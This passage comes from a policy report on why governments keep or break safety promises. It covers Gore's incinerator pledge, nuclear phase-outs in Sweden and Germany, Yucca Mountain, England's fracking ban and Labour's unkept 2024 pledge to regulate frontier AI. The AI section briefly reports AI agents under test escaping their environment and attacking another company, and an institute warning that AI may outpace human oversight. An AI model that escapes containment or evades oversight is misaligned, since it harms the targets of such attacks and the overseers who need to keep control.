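Some of Gore's own people thought he had changed course. A former member of his Senate staff told Salon, "To this day I don't know why the 180." McGinty answered that Gore had been completely consistent and had pushed the law as far as it allowed a vice president to go. A vice president has no authority of his own over the EPA, but Gore had made the promise on behalf of the whole administration.

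### The ombudsman's report and the plant's later record

Martin's investigation resulted from pressure on Gore. In January 2000, activists planned a protest against him just before the New Hampshire primary, but called it off when the White House agreed to let the ombudsman review the case. That autumn, Martin recommended closing the incinerator for six months while new tests established whether it was safe. Kennedy said Gore supported this.

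EPA ordered tests but let the plant keep running, Leigh reported in *Incinerator passes environmental test* in March 2001. WTI's general manager said the first results showed no harm to the environment and that Martin's report "does not represent a search for truth". The manager also wanted the ombudsman's office to have more technically competent staff.

Martin's office was weak in a different way, because it depended on the agency it was supposed to investigate. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in its *Comments on Draft Guidance for National Hazardous Waste and Superfund Ombudsman* that Martin's performance rating was written by one of the officials whose decisions he was examining in the WTI case. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (2001) likewise concluded that EPA's ombudsmen were not independent enough. The Texas Observer (2002) reported that Christine Whitman,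 who ran EPA under George W. Bush, spent months trying to curb Martin's powers, and that the effort ended in a raid on his offices in April 2002 and his departure.

By the 2000 election, federal and state regulators had recorded more than 100 violations at the plant, including 27 fires and two explosions. Its federal permit had expired in 1995 but remained in force while Ohio considered a new one. In June 2000, EPA classified the plant as a "significant non-complier". This poor record doesn't prove that the plant made people ill. In a 1997 assessment, EPA judged the risks acceptable, and a state health official blamed the town's high cancer death rate mainly on smoking and poor nutrition.

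The plant was still operating in August 2015, under the name Heritage Thermal Services, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Residents of Ohio town see 'environmental justice' as empty promise* (2015). A flash fire had killed a worker there in 2011. In July 2013, a malfunction scattered about 760 pounds of ash over nearby neighbourhoods, and the city told people to wash their garden fruit and vegetables. The EPA also cited nearly 200 times between 2010 and 2014 when the plant exceeded its hydrocarbon limit. The company replied that the plant was over the limit 0.018 percent of the time.

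The school is gone; in 2010, the local board of education accepted a bid to demolish it, citing both the shrinking population and the incinerator. The plant still had local support, including from the mayor, and was the town's largest taxpayer.

### Which explanation fits best

The legal defence is weak on the three tests of whether an obstacle was real or an excuse: whether Gore could have foreseen it, whether the administration used its powers, and whether the administration published its reasons.

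Gore could have foreseen most of the difficulty. The permit was nine years old, and opponents had been losing in court. When he made the December statement, WTI had already scheduled its test burn for January, as Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reported that week. The company said his announcement would not change its plans. He could not be sure that Reilly's agency would approve the test before the inauguration, but that was an obvious possibility.

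The administration could have delayed approval in April, sought to terminate the permit, or stayed neutral when residents went to court, but it did none of these. Each might have failed, and there were decent arguments against termination in particular. But a government that wanted to keep the promise would probably have tried at least one.

EPA publicly explained why it considered the permit valid, and GAO checked its reasoning. But the administration never properly explained why it let the plant open before GAO had finished. Its spokespeople said at different times that it could not act and that it had found nothing wrong.

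Bush's officials took the decision about the test burn away from Gore, but they did not decide whether the incinerator could operate. The record therefore favours the view that Gore, or the people around him, changed their minds. Even without Reilly's testimony, the Clinton administration's conduct between January and April 1993 suggests that it had stopped trying to keep the promise.

Their reasons for changing their minds are much less certain. Respect for the regulatory process, fear of losing in court and worry about jobs could all have contributed, and there is no good evidence for ranking them. The claim that Stephens was behind the change is the weakest explanation. GAO carried out the investigation Gore had asked for, but the promise was to have answers before the plant opened, so the promise counts as unfulfilled.

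## What made promises on nuclear power, nuclear waste and fracking last or fail

Gore's promise on the Ohio incinerator failed less than three months after he took office. Other safety promises failed years later, after governments had begun to keep them or had made them law. Even without lobbying or bad faith, a promise can fail because of what economists call time inconsistency, where the best policy for a government to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

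*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, dams to protect them are worth paying for. The government announces that it will never build dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect any houses already there, so they build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the dams.

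A promise to close a reactor can fail in the same way. Suppose closing one ten years from now would bring safety benefits worth £2 billion. If the power company has built a replacement by then, closure costs £1 billion. If it hasn't, closure causes shortages that cost £3 billion. On these invented figures, a government that reaches the tenth year without a replacement does better to break its promise, so a company that wants to keep its reactor has good reason not to build the replacement.

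Kydland and Prescott set out the general case in a model with two periods. The public's welfare, S, depends on the government's policies now and later, π₁ and π₂, and on what firms and households decide in each period, x₁ and x₂. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so the government chooses π₂ without counting any effect on it. But firms chose x₁ partly by guessing what π₂ would be. The best plan takes account of this, which adds a term to the calculation:

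(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The factor before the bracket measures how much early decisions respond to the later policy. The bracket measures how much those decisions matter to the public, both directly and through their effect on later decisions. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by deciding as it goes along. For a reactor, neither is zero, because companies plan power stations years ahead.

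The government in this model is honest and far-sighted, but Kydland and Prescott write that nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do now.

The model also assumes that the government's aims never change, which limits what it can explain. Elections often replace ministers who want to close a reactor with ministers who want to keep it open. This change in aims is not time inconsistency in the strict sense, but a company that expects it has the same reason not to prepare for the closure.

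### Ways to bind a later government

Governments can use commitment devices to make a policy harder or more expensive to abandon. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes rules as constraints set on policymakers in advance. A rule can require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", or different responses to different events. A reactor law could likewise set a fixed closing date or require closure if inspectors found a particular fault.

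To repeal a promise that has been put into statute, a later government has to find a majority and argue its case in public. This is an obstacle to a minister who would rather drop the policy quietly, but a small one to a party that has just won an election promising repeal. A deadline gives companies a date to plan for, but if it is decades away, many governments will have the chance to move it.

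Politicians can also hand the decision to an independent regulator, which doesn't have to win elections. This only works if the regulator has the power to decide and the money to do its job. The economist David Henderson similarly describes the US constitution, enforced by independent judges, as a way to handle the credibility problem.

A coalition agreement lets each party threaten to leave if its partners abandon what they agreed, but a party has to get its promise into the agreement first. Having to pay compensation can make a promise harder to keep or harder to abandon. It discourages a government from closing a plant if the owner can claim for lost profits, and from breaking a contract it has already signed.

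### Fälldin and the Swedish reactors

Thorbjörn Fälldin, who led Sweden's Centre Party, made nuclear power a central issue in the election of September 19, 1976. Five reactors were running, and a sixth, Barsebäck 2, was nearly ready to start. Fälldin promised not to take part in a government that started new reactors, and said no cabinet seat was worth giving up his convictions for. He also wanted Sweden to stop using nuclear power by 1985.

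Fälldin became prime minister on October 8, the first in 40 years who was not a Social Democrat. But his party held only 86 of the coalition's 180 seats in parliament, and its partners, the Moderates and the People's Party, both favoured nuclear power. To form the government, he agreed to let Barsebäck 2 start, which broke the most specific part of his promise within three weeks of the election.

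In return, he got the Stipulation Act of April 1977. It barred companies from loading fuel into further reactors until they had a contract for reprocessing the spent fuel and could show how and where they would store the remaining waste with complete safety. A company that did not want to reprocess had to show the same for the spent fuel itself.

"Complete safety" sounds like an impossible standard, and some supporters of the law probably hoped it was. But the power companies set up a joint research project and, by the end of 1977, had a plan for burying the waste in bedrock. The law had turned a political dispute into a technical one, which the companies were much better equipped to win. It also had a lasting benefit that few people had expected, since Sweden is now building a repository based on a later version of that research.

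In the autumn of 1978, the coalition parties could not agree on whether two more finished reactors met the law's conditions. Fälldin resigned in October, and his government left office on October 18. His giving up the post of prime minister over the issue is good evidence that he had meant what he said. But his resignation did not get the promise kept, because a minority government of the People's Party took over.

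A reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Sweden's Social Democrats, who had opposed a referendum on nuclear power, now accepted one, and parliament delayed new reactors until after the vote. On March 23, 1980, about 58 percent of voters chose one of two options that allowed up to 12 reactors before an eventual phase-out, and about 39 percent chose to close them all within ten years. Fälldin, who had returned as prime minister, accepted the result. Six more reactors started up by 1985.

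After the referendum, parliament set an end date for nuclear power of 2010, which was 30 years away. The politicians who chose that date did not have to arrange the replacement electricity. Parliament dropped it in 1997. In February 2009, the governing parties, which again included Fälldin's Centre Party, agreed to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Sweden still has six working reactors. Barsebäck 2, the reactor Fälldin had conceded, closed in 2005 after the state agreed to compensate its owner.

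### Germany's two phase-outs

Germany's Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the Greens had always opposed it. After the two parties won the 1998 election, their coalition agreement promised to pass a law before the next election that would regulate the exit from nuclear power "comprehensively and irreversibly".

They kept the promise to legislate. The government negotiated a deal with the power companies in 2000, then passed a law, dated April 22, 2002, that banned new nuclear plants. The law gave each existing plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, roughly enough for a total working life of 32 years, rather than a closing date. A company could transfer some of the allowance from an older plant to a newer one. Because the companies had agreed to these terms, the government did not have to compensate them.

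The allowances had the kind of weakness Kydland and Prescott described. A company that expected a friendlier government could produce less electricity so that an old reactor's allowance lasted until after an election. Critics accused EnBW, one of the four big power companies, of doing this at its oldest reactor, Neckarwestheim 1.

Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats opposed the law and led the government after the 2005 election, but it survived because their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, refused to change it. In 2009, Merkel was able to form a government with the Free Democrats instead. Both parties had campaigned for longer reactor lives, and in October 2010 parliament extended them by an average of 12 years.

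Business wanted longer reactor lives, and in August 2010 about 40 prominent executives and other public figures signed a newspaper appeal calling for them. But the supposedly irreversible phase-out ended because voters elected parties that had openly promised to extend reactor lives, so its reversal is a poor example of lobbyists overriding the electorate.

The extension lasted only months. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension three days later. After a state election on March 27, the Greens took the lead in the government of Baden-Württemberg, a rich state the Christian Democrats had run for decades. On June 30, the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to return to a phase-out. The new law, in force from August 6, closed eight reactors immediately and set closing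 dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

The power companies had spent money expecting Merkel to keep her 2009 election promise, and they sued when she broke it. On December 6, 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for electricity allowances that some had held since 2002 and could no longer use in full, and for investments that some had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021, the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, including €2.285 billion for unused allowances and €142.5 million for wasted investments.

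The bill was large but didn't stop the policy, partly because it arrived ten years after the decision. When Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for another three and a half months. They closed on April 15, 2023, almost 25 years after the Social Democrats and Greens made their agreement.

The second phase-out was more durable than the first because it had fixed dates and the main parties on both sides had voted for it. The immediate closure of eight reactors also helped, since a later government could not have reopened them simply by repealing the law.

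### Bush, Obama and Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in the Nevada desert, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 1987, Congress made it the only site the government would study for permanent storage of the country's most dangerous nuclear waste. Most Nevada politicians have fought the plan ever since.

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush assured Nevadans that "sound science, and not politics" would determine decisions on storing nuclear waste, and that he would not approve sending waste to any site that had not been found scientifically safe. He won the state narrowly. On February 15, 2002, he recommended Yucca Mountain to Congress as the site for a nuclear waste repository. The governor of Nevada objected, as the law allowed, but Congress overrode him, and Bush signed the resolution in July.

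Many Nevadans felt betrayed, but Bush had never promised to reject the site, and he could point out that the Energy Department had studied it for two decades. His approval only allowed the department to apply for a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent safety regulator, would decide whether to grant it.

But the science was less settled than his assurance implied. In December 2001, the General Accounting Office counted 293 technical questions that the Energy Department still had to answer for the regulator. A month later, an independent board of scientists created by Congress to review the work called the technical basis for the department's estimates of the repository's performance "weak to moderate". Bush had not said who would decide that a site was safe or how certain they had to be, so a coder couldn't fairly score the assurance as kept or broken. As with Gore's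 promise about the incinerator, many local people heard a firmer commitment than the candidate had made.

Barack Obama's promise was much easier to check. At a debate in Las Vegas in January 2008, he said he would "end the notion of Yucca Mountain". In March 2010, his administration asked to withdraw the licence application that the Bush administration had submitted. The NRC's licensing board refused, finding that the law did not allow the Energy Department to withdraw it. The commission's members split evenly over the refusal, but the commission suspended the case in 2011. By then, Congress had stopped providing money.

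A federal appeals court ruled on August 13, 2013 that the NRC was breaking the law by not spending the roughly $11 million it still had for reviewing the application. The NRC staff's safety report, finished in January 2015, found that the design met most of the safety requirements but that the department did not own the necessary land and water rights. With the money almost gone, the hearings never restarted, and the court victory brought the project's supporters no closer to a repository.

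According to OKdiario's *America built a nuclear tomb under the Nevada desert*, the government had spent nearly $15 billion on the nuclear waste repository in Nevada, and government auditors found that the Energy Department had cited no technical or safety reason for ending the project. This suggests that the decision was political, though it doesn't prove that the site was safe. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who led the Senate's Democrats, had opposed the repository for years.

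Donald Trump asked Congress for money to revive the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project in his first term but gave up in 2020, when he was seeking re-election. The subject is still politically risky for Republicans in Nevada. A congressional candidate endorsed by Trump wrote that Nevada could offer solutions for storing waste, but his campaign then insisted that he would fight any attempt to put it at Yucca Mountain, according to *O'Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a "complicated question"* in American Journal News, a partisan outlet.

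Obama's halt to the Yucca Mountain project has lasted through Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, and into Trump's second term. The Pahrump Valley Times article *'Yucca Mountain is dead'* reports that Trump's Energy Department made preliminary agreements in 2026 with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, which might host centres for handling nuclear fuel and waste. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the Nevada site as unfinished and abandoned.

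Yucca Mountain is still the nuclear waste site designated in federal law, but Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that the licensing case is suspended and nobody has authorised construction. The Energy Department expects that Congress would have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site, according to Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. Nevada's two senators have reintroduced a bill to repeal that clause.

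Paying damages has done little to make the US government keep its promise to collect nuclear waste. The government signed contracts to start collecting spent fuel from power companies by January 31, 1998, and has since paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so. The money comes from a permanent fund for legal judgments, so the payments don't reduce any department's budget and no politician has to vote for them.

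The long failure has also made new promises harder to believe. When officials in West Virginia offered a quarry near Harpers Ferry for one of the new federal centres, residents objected and the governor withdrew the state. Homeland Security News Wire says that one question behind such disputes is how a town that takes waste temporarily can be sure anyone will ever remove it. The host town faces a problem of time inconsistency, because the government has much less reason to spend billions on moving the waste once it has arrived.

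### The fracking moratorium in England

In August 2019, fracking at a site near Blackpool caused an earthquake of magnitude 2.9. The regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that it could not accurately predict such earthquakes, and on November 2 the Conservative government stopped giving consent for fracking in England. In its manifesto that month, the party promised not to support fracking "unless the science shows categorically that it can be done safely".

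This was a status quo pledge, and governments keep almost nine in ten of those. But the restriction was only a ministerial policy, so one minister could remove it with a statement. Liz Truss, who became prime minister in September 2022, wanted more domestic gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up prices. Her government lifted the moratorium on September 22, saying it was "appropriate to pursue all means" of producing more oil and gas (quoted in Keating, *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*).

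A British Geological Survey review published the same day found that forecasting these earthquakes was still a scientific challenge, and did not supply the proof the manifesto had required. Truss had therefore reversed the pledge, which upset many Conservative MPs. On October 19, a Labour motion on fracking led to chaos in the House of Commons as Conservative whips pressed their members to vote against it. Truss announced her resignation the next day, mainly because of the financial crisis that had followed her tax cuts.

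Truss's successor, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament on October 26 that he stood by the manifesto, and his government restored the moratorium the next day. The moratorium had been lifted for five weeks, and no company had fracked a well in that time. Someone who scored the pledge only at the end of the term, in 2024, would correctly call it kept but would miss how easily Truss had reversed the policy.

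Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to ban fracking "for good", but ministers were slow to start. In October 2025, Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, promised a law to end new onshore oil and gas licences in England, according to Drill or Drop's *Government to block new onshore oil and gas licences and ban fracking* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Labour Declares War on Fracking* predicted a bill before the end of that year. The government did not announce one until the King's Speech in May 2026, with a note saying it would include "delivering the commitment to ban fracking", according to Argus Media's *UK to introduce Energy Independence Bill* (2026).

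The promise survived a change of prime minister. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, and his energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, introduced the Energy Independence Bill on November 4 (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026). MPs approved it in principle on December 3 by 250 votes to 84. Ayes and Noes' *Energy Independence Bill be read a second time* (2026) lists 243 Labour members in favour and 77 Conservatives against. MPs still had to scrutinise the bill in detail, and the House of Lords then had to pass it.

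Labour did this under considerable pressure. City AM's *King's Speech* describes growing calls for the party to drop its promise of no new oil and gas licences, especially after war in Iran nearly doubled the price of crude oil. Most of that pressure concerned the North Sea, where companies have large businesses to protect. England's shale gas companies had much less to lose and far fewer workers to defend them, so the fracking ban is a weaker test of whether a government can resist an industry.

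The bill also does less than the manifesto suggests. It would end new licences, including any that companies could use for fracking, but existing onshore licences would stay under the moratorium, as Drill or Drop's *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (2025) explains. A minister gave the House of Lords much the same account in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026). *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, says that the bill "effectively" bans fracking. That is true only while ministers keep the moratorium for existing licences, and Truss showed how easily a minister can lift it.

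The moratorium covers only high-volume fracking of shale, which the Petroleum Act defines by how much fluid a company injects. The UK government (2026) told petitioners in January that it was still reviewing its policy on fracking with smaller volumes. If the bill passes unchanged, "partly fulfilled" would be a reasonable score. Until then, the promise to ban fracking is delayed, and Labour has until the next election to keep it.

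A statute would make the ban on new licences harder to reverse. NS Energy's *UK government to ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* notes that a future government would need a parliamentary majority to repeal it. But the Conservatives and Reform UK, a right-wing party that supports fracking, have already promised to overturn the ban, and either would probably have that majority if it won outright. Northern Ireland has moved from a moratorium to legislation more quickly. The Journal's *‘Important milestone’ as Northern Ireland moves closer to fracking ban* reports that the Assembly agreed to remove officials' power to license onshore drilling, following a moratorium that began in December 2024.

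### Accidents and energy shortages

Accidents explain several of these policy changes better than any commitment device. Three Mile Island led to Sweden's referendum, Chernobyl persuaded the German Social Democrats to support a phase-out, and Fukushima led Merkel to abandon a three-month-old law. The earthquake near Blackpool was tiny by comparison, but it ended fracking in England.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such events focusing events, and argues in *After Disaster* (1997) that their effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Germany and Britain reacted differently to Fukushima, which fits his argument well. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, a Green party with an election two weeks away and a recent phase-out law to return to. Britain had none of these, and its government kept planning new reactors after its chief nuclear inspector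 found no reason to close the existing ones.

Energy shortages push politicians to relax restrictions on energy sources. The 2022 gas crisis led Truss to lift the fracking moratorium and Germany to delay its last nuclear closures, and the war in Iran strengthened the case against Labour's licensing ban. If a promise to restrict an energy source has to last for decades, ministers can expect at least one strong argument for breaking it.

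An accident doesn't prove that the politicians who reacted to it were right. German engineers learned little from Fukushima about the risk of a tsunami in Germany, but the accident showed that a rich country with experienced engineers could lose control of several reactors at once. Merkel said this had changed her view of the risk. Her party also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg, and her decision alone doesn't show how much each consideration influenced her.

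### Why some of the promises lasted

| Promise | Legal form | Outcome | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fälldin, 1976: start no new reactors | Coalition deal, then the 1977 Stipulation Act | He let Barsebäck 2 start but no others before the 1980 referendum | Under three weeks for Barsebäck 2; until 1980 for the rest |
| Social Democrats and Greens, 1998: end nuclear power | Deal with companies, then the 2002 law | Parliament weakened the law in 2010 and restored a phase-out in 2011; last closures in 2023 | Eight years at first; the closures still stand |
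| Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, 2009: extend reactor lives | 2010 law | Merkel reversed it after Fukushima | Less than a year |
| Bush, 2000: let "sound science" decide on Yucca Mountain | None | He approved the site in 2002 | Too vague to say |
| Obama, 2008: end the Yucca Mountain project | Administrative decision, with no change in the law | Work stopped, but the site is still designated | Since 2010 |
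| Conservatives, 2019: no fracking without proof of safety | Ministerial policy | Truss lifted the moratorium and Sunak restored it | Almost three years, then again after a five-week gap |
| Labour, 2024: ban fracking for good | Bill for new licences; ministerial policy for existing ones | The bill passed its second reading in December 2026 | Not yet in law |

In these cases, a promise's legal form was a weak guide to how long it lasted. Obama's halt at Yucca Mountain had the weakest legal basis, and a court found that the regulator had broken the law by going along with it. Yet the halt has outlasted both Germany's first phase-out law and the 2010 law that replaced its timetable.

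What an opponent has to do to undo a policy is a better predictor of whether it lasts. Restarting Yucca Mountain would require annual funding from Congress and years of hearings, despite opposition from Nevada, a state both parties want to win. Reopening Barsebäck or the German reactors would mean rebuilding much of what their owners have dismantled. By contrast, Truss lifted the fracking moratorium with just a ministerial statement, and Merkel changed the 2002 law with just her existing majority.

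This also explains why promises to stop something often last longer than promises to build something safely. A repository has to get through many steps, and an opponent can stop it by blocking any one of them. Promises that require continuous action, such as funding inspectors or enforcing rules on a growing industry, are easier to abandon because a later government only has to do less.

Promises were also vulnerable when companies had already built all or part of what the politicians wanted to stop. Fälldin gave way when Barsebäck 2 was almost finished, and Moon did so when Shin-Kori 5 and 6 were partly built. The German parties avoided much of this difficulty by letting the reactors run for most of their planned lives. The companies accepted the resulting law, but the phase-out was so slow that the next government could interrupt it.

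These cases don't show how often such promises fail. People remember Fälldin because he resigned and the German phase-out because it changed direction twice. Historians would not write about a government that promised to keep a reactor ban and did so without any argument. Choosing famous cases therefore makes failure look more common than it is, though it could also hide promises that lapsed so quietly that nobody wrote about them.

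The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. The fracking pledge of 2019 was in force at the end of the term but not throughout it. In 2002, Germany's Social Democrats and Greens passed the law they had promised. It failed the test of durability in 2010, but by 2023 the parties had got most of what they wanted. The cases also aren't independent, since the same accident revived one German promise and ended another.

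Seven promises are too few to give a useful estimate of how often such promises fail, even if they were drawn at random. If three of the seven failed, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 10 to 82 percent. To estimate the rate properly, researchers would have to list every promise on hazardous technologies in a large set of manifestos before looking up what happened to any of them.

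## Britain's 2024 promise to regulate the most powerful AI models

The Labour manifesto that promised to ban fracking also promised to regulate AI developers. By the start of December 2026, the fracking ban had reached Parliament, but the government had not published even a draft law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

Britain's 2024 promise is the fullest test so far of whether a government keeps a pledge on AI safety. Labour has had almost two and a half years to act, with the kind of majority under which earlier British governments kept 86 percent of their pledges at least in part.

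### What Labour promised

Labour's promise of "binding regulation" in June 2024 broke with the approach of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which had relied on existing regulators and companies' cooperation. But Sunak had accepted in November 2023 that "binding requirements" would probably be needed one day, according to The Independent's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants*. The two parties therefore disagreed mainly about when to introduce such rules.

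Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had already been more specific in February 2024, when he said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code. It would require companies to share their test data with the government, tell it if they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, lawyers at Bird & Bird, suggested in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that this code might become the basis of the new law.

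Kyle promised to put the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government had founded in November 2023, on a statutory footing. The institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them, so developers can choose which models to submit and when. A legal duty would have taken that choice away from them.

The proposal was not especially radical. Transformer expected the law to turn voluntary commitments that developers had made in Seoul that May into legal duties. A few rich companies would then have had to write safety plans, follow them and test their models for dangerous capabilities.

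### How the bill slipped

Politico reported before the election that civil servants were already drafting a law, but that it would probably miss the first King's Speech. The speech, in July 2024, did not include the law, only the hedged commitment to seek legislation. Deniston and colleagues found nothing about the planned law's contents in the speech or the briefing notes. They supposed that ministers had not yet had time to work out the details, a fair explanation given that the government was less than two weeks old.

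In November 2024, Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. The law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The expected consultation and draft bill did not appear. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June, it reported a further delay of at least a year so that Kyle could prepare a larger bill that also covered copyright.

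Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The renaming did not itself break a promise, though it has drawn a lot of criticism. Kyle had promised the institute legal powers, which it lacked both before and after the change.

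Prime Minister Keir Starmer moved Kyle to another department in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Two months later, a member of the House of Lords asked what powers over superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) the government was considering for its planned legislation. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

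Ministers were now close to the Conservative position that Labour had campaigned against. Labour's manifesto had called regulators "ill-equipped" to deal with technologies that cut across industries.

In December 2025, the Labour MP Alex Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year after the election. That month Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former employee of the communications regulator Ofcom, told the Commons that governments had tried to help innovation by holding back from regulating the internet, and that a few large companies had largely taken it over (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025).

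A new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, again without an AI bill. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, an article for the left-wing magazine Chartist, Hansen argues that the government had by then abandoned the pledge in favour of Kendall's much weaker "Regulating for Growth" Bill. He complains that oversight of AI is split between agencies that deal with products already in use, while the American companies that design the models escape it.

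Hansen is a critic of the government, but his complaint is relevant to scoring this promise. Labour promised to impose duties on AI developers. Even good rules for the hospitals and banks that use AI would not fulfil that promise, and a law to help regulators promote growth would do even less.

By this second King's Speech, ministers could no longer say that they were new to office. On May 20, when a Labour MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, a minister replied that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary proceedings.

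### Burnham's first months

After replacing Starmer on July 20, 2026, Andy Burnham dismissed Kendall, closed her department and moved most of its work into the business department. He also promoted Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, who became the first British AI minister to attend cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). Ball (2026) noted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that some AI policy would move to a new office serving the prime minister, though some experts questioned how this would work in practice.

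The Financial Times described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to have an AI minister in the cabinet.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with stricter duties for riskier systems.

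On September 8, Sobel introduced his own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would make it a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, to develop AI capable of seriously damaging British security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill: a backbencher introduced it, and the government has not given it parliamentary time. Such bills rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on November 13.

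The bill should not count towards Labour's pledge, even if MPs debate it at length. A backbencher wrote it with a campaign group, and it would ban a kind of AI system that does not yet exist, whereas the manifesto promised to regulate companies already in business.

Later in September, Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

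Burnham could have started with the more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, that supported an initiative led by Norway and Finland to write global rules. He did not sign, saying his plan for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, would bring in such proposals. Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that British officials had meanwhile told AI companies they expected full sight of new models, and had threatened to legislate if they did not get it.

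Labour promised in its manifesto to legislate, but by September 2026 legislation had become a threat that officials might carry out if companies did not cooperate.

### The Liaison Committee and the Manchester Compact

On November 29, AISI wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that the trend was accelerating. The institute was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but believed that AI could, on its present course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising a Politico report, adds that the institute saw no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would be enough for much more powerful systems.

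Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said AI was at a "tipping point" where it could become a technology that "creates significant harm" (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He was also dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said the attackers had used AI tools.

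He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree at their summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
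- AI serves useful purposes such as medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are close to what Kyle promised in February 2024, except that he promised to make them British law. Meanwhile, Burnham has asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help in testing their models.

When MPs asked him directly whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the Manchester summit, and UA.News reports that he said waiting until then would be too late. But as of December 2 the government had given no timetable for a law, and it had not announced one since.

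This condition is new, since the manifesto did not make British regulation depend on agreement abroad. The G20 usually works by consensus, so the United States could block a compact. If Burnham means to wait for one, he has given Trump a veto over a promise Labour made to British voters. But he may not intend to wait, since he also said governments might have to act sooner.

### The cyber security bill

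Ministers can point to one bill with some bearing on AI developers, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for providers of services such as energy, water and health, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On October 19, 2026, the government proposed an amendment on incidents involving AI.

Accounts of the amendment differ widely. In an opinion article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. For example, if a power company used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier.

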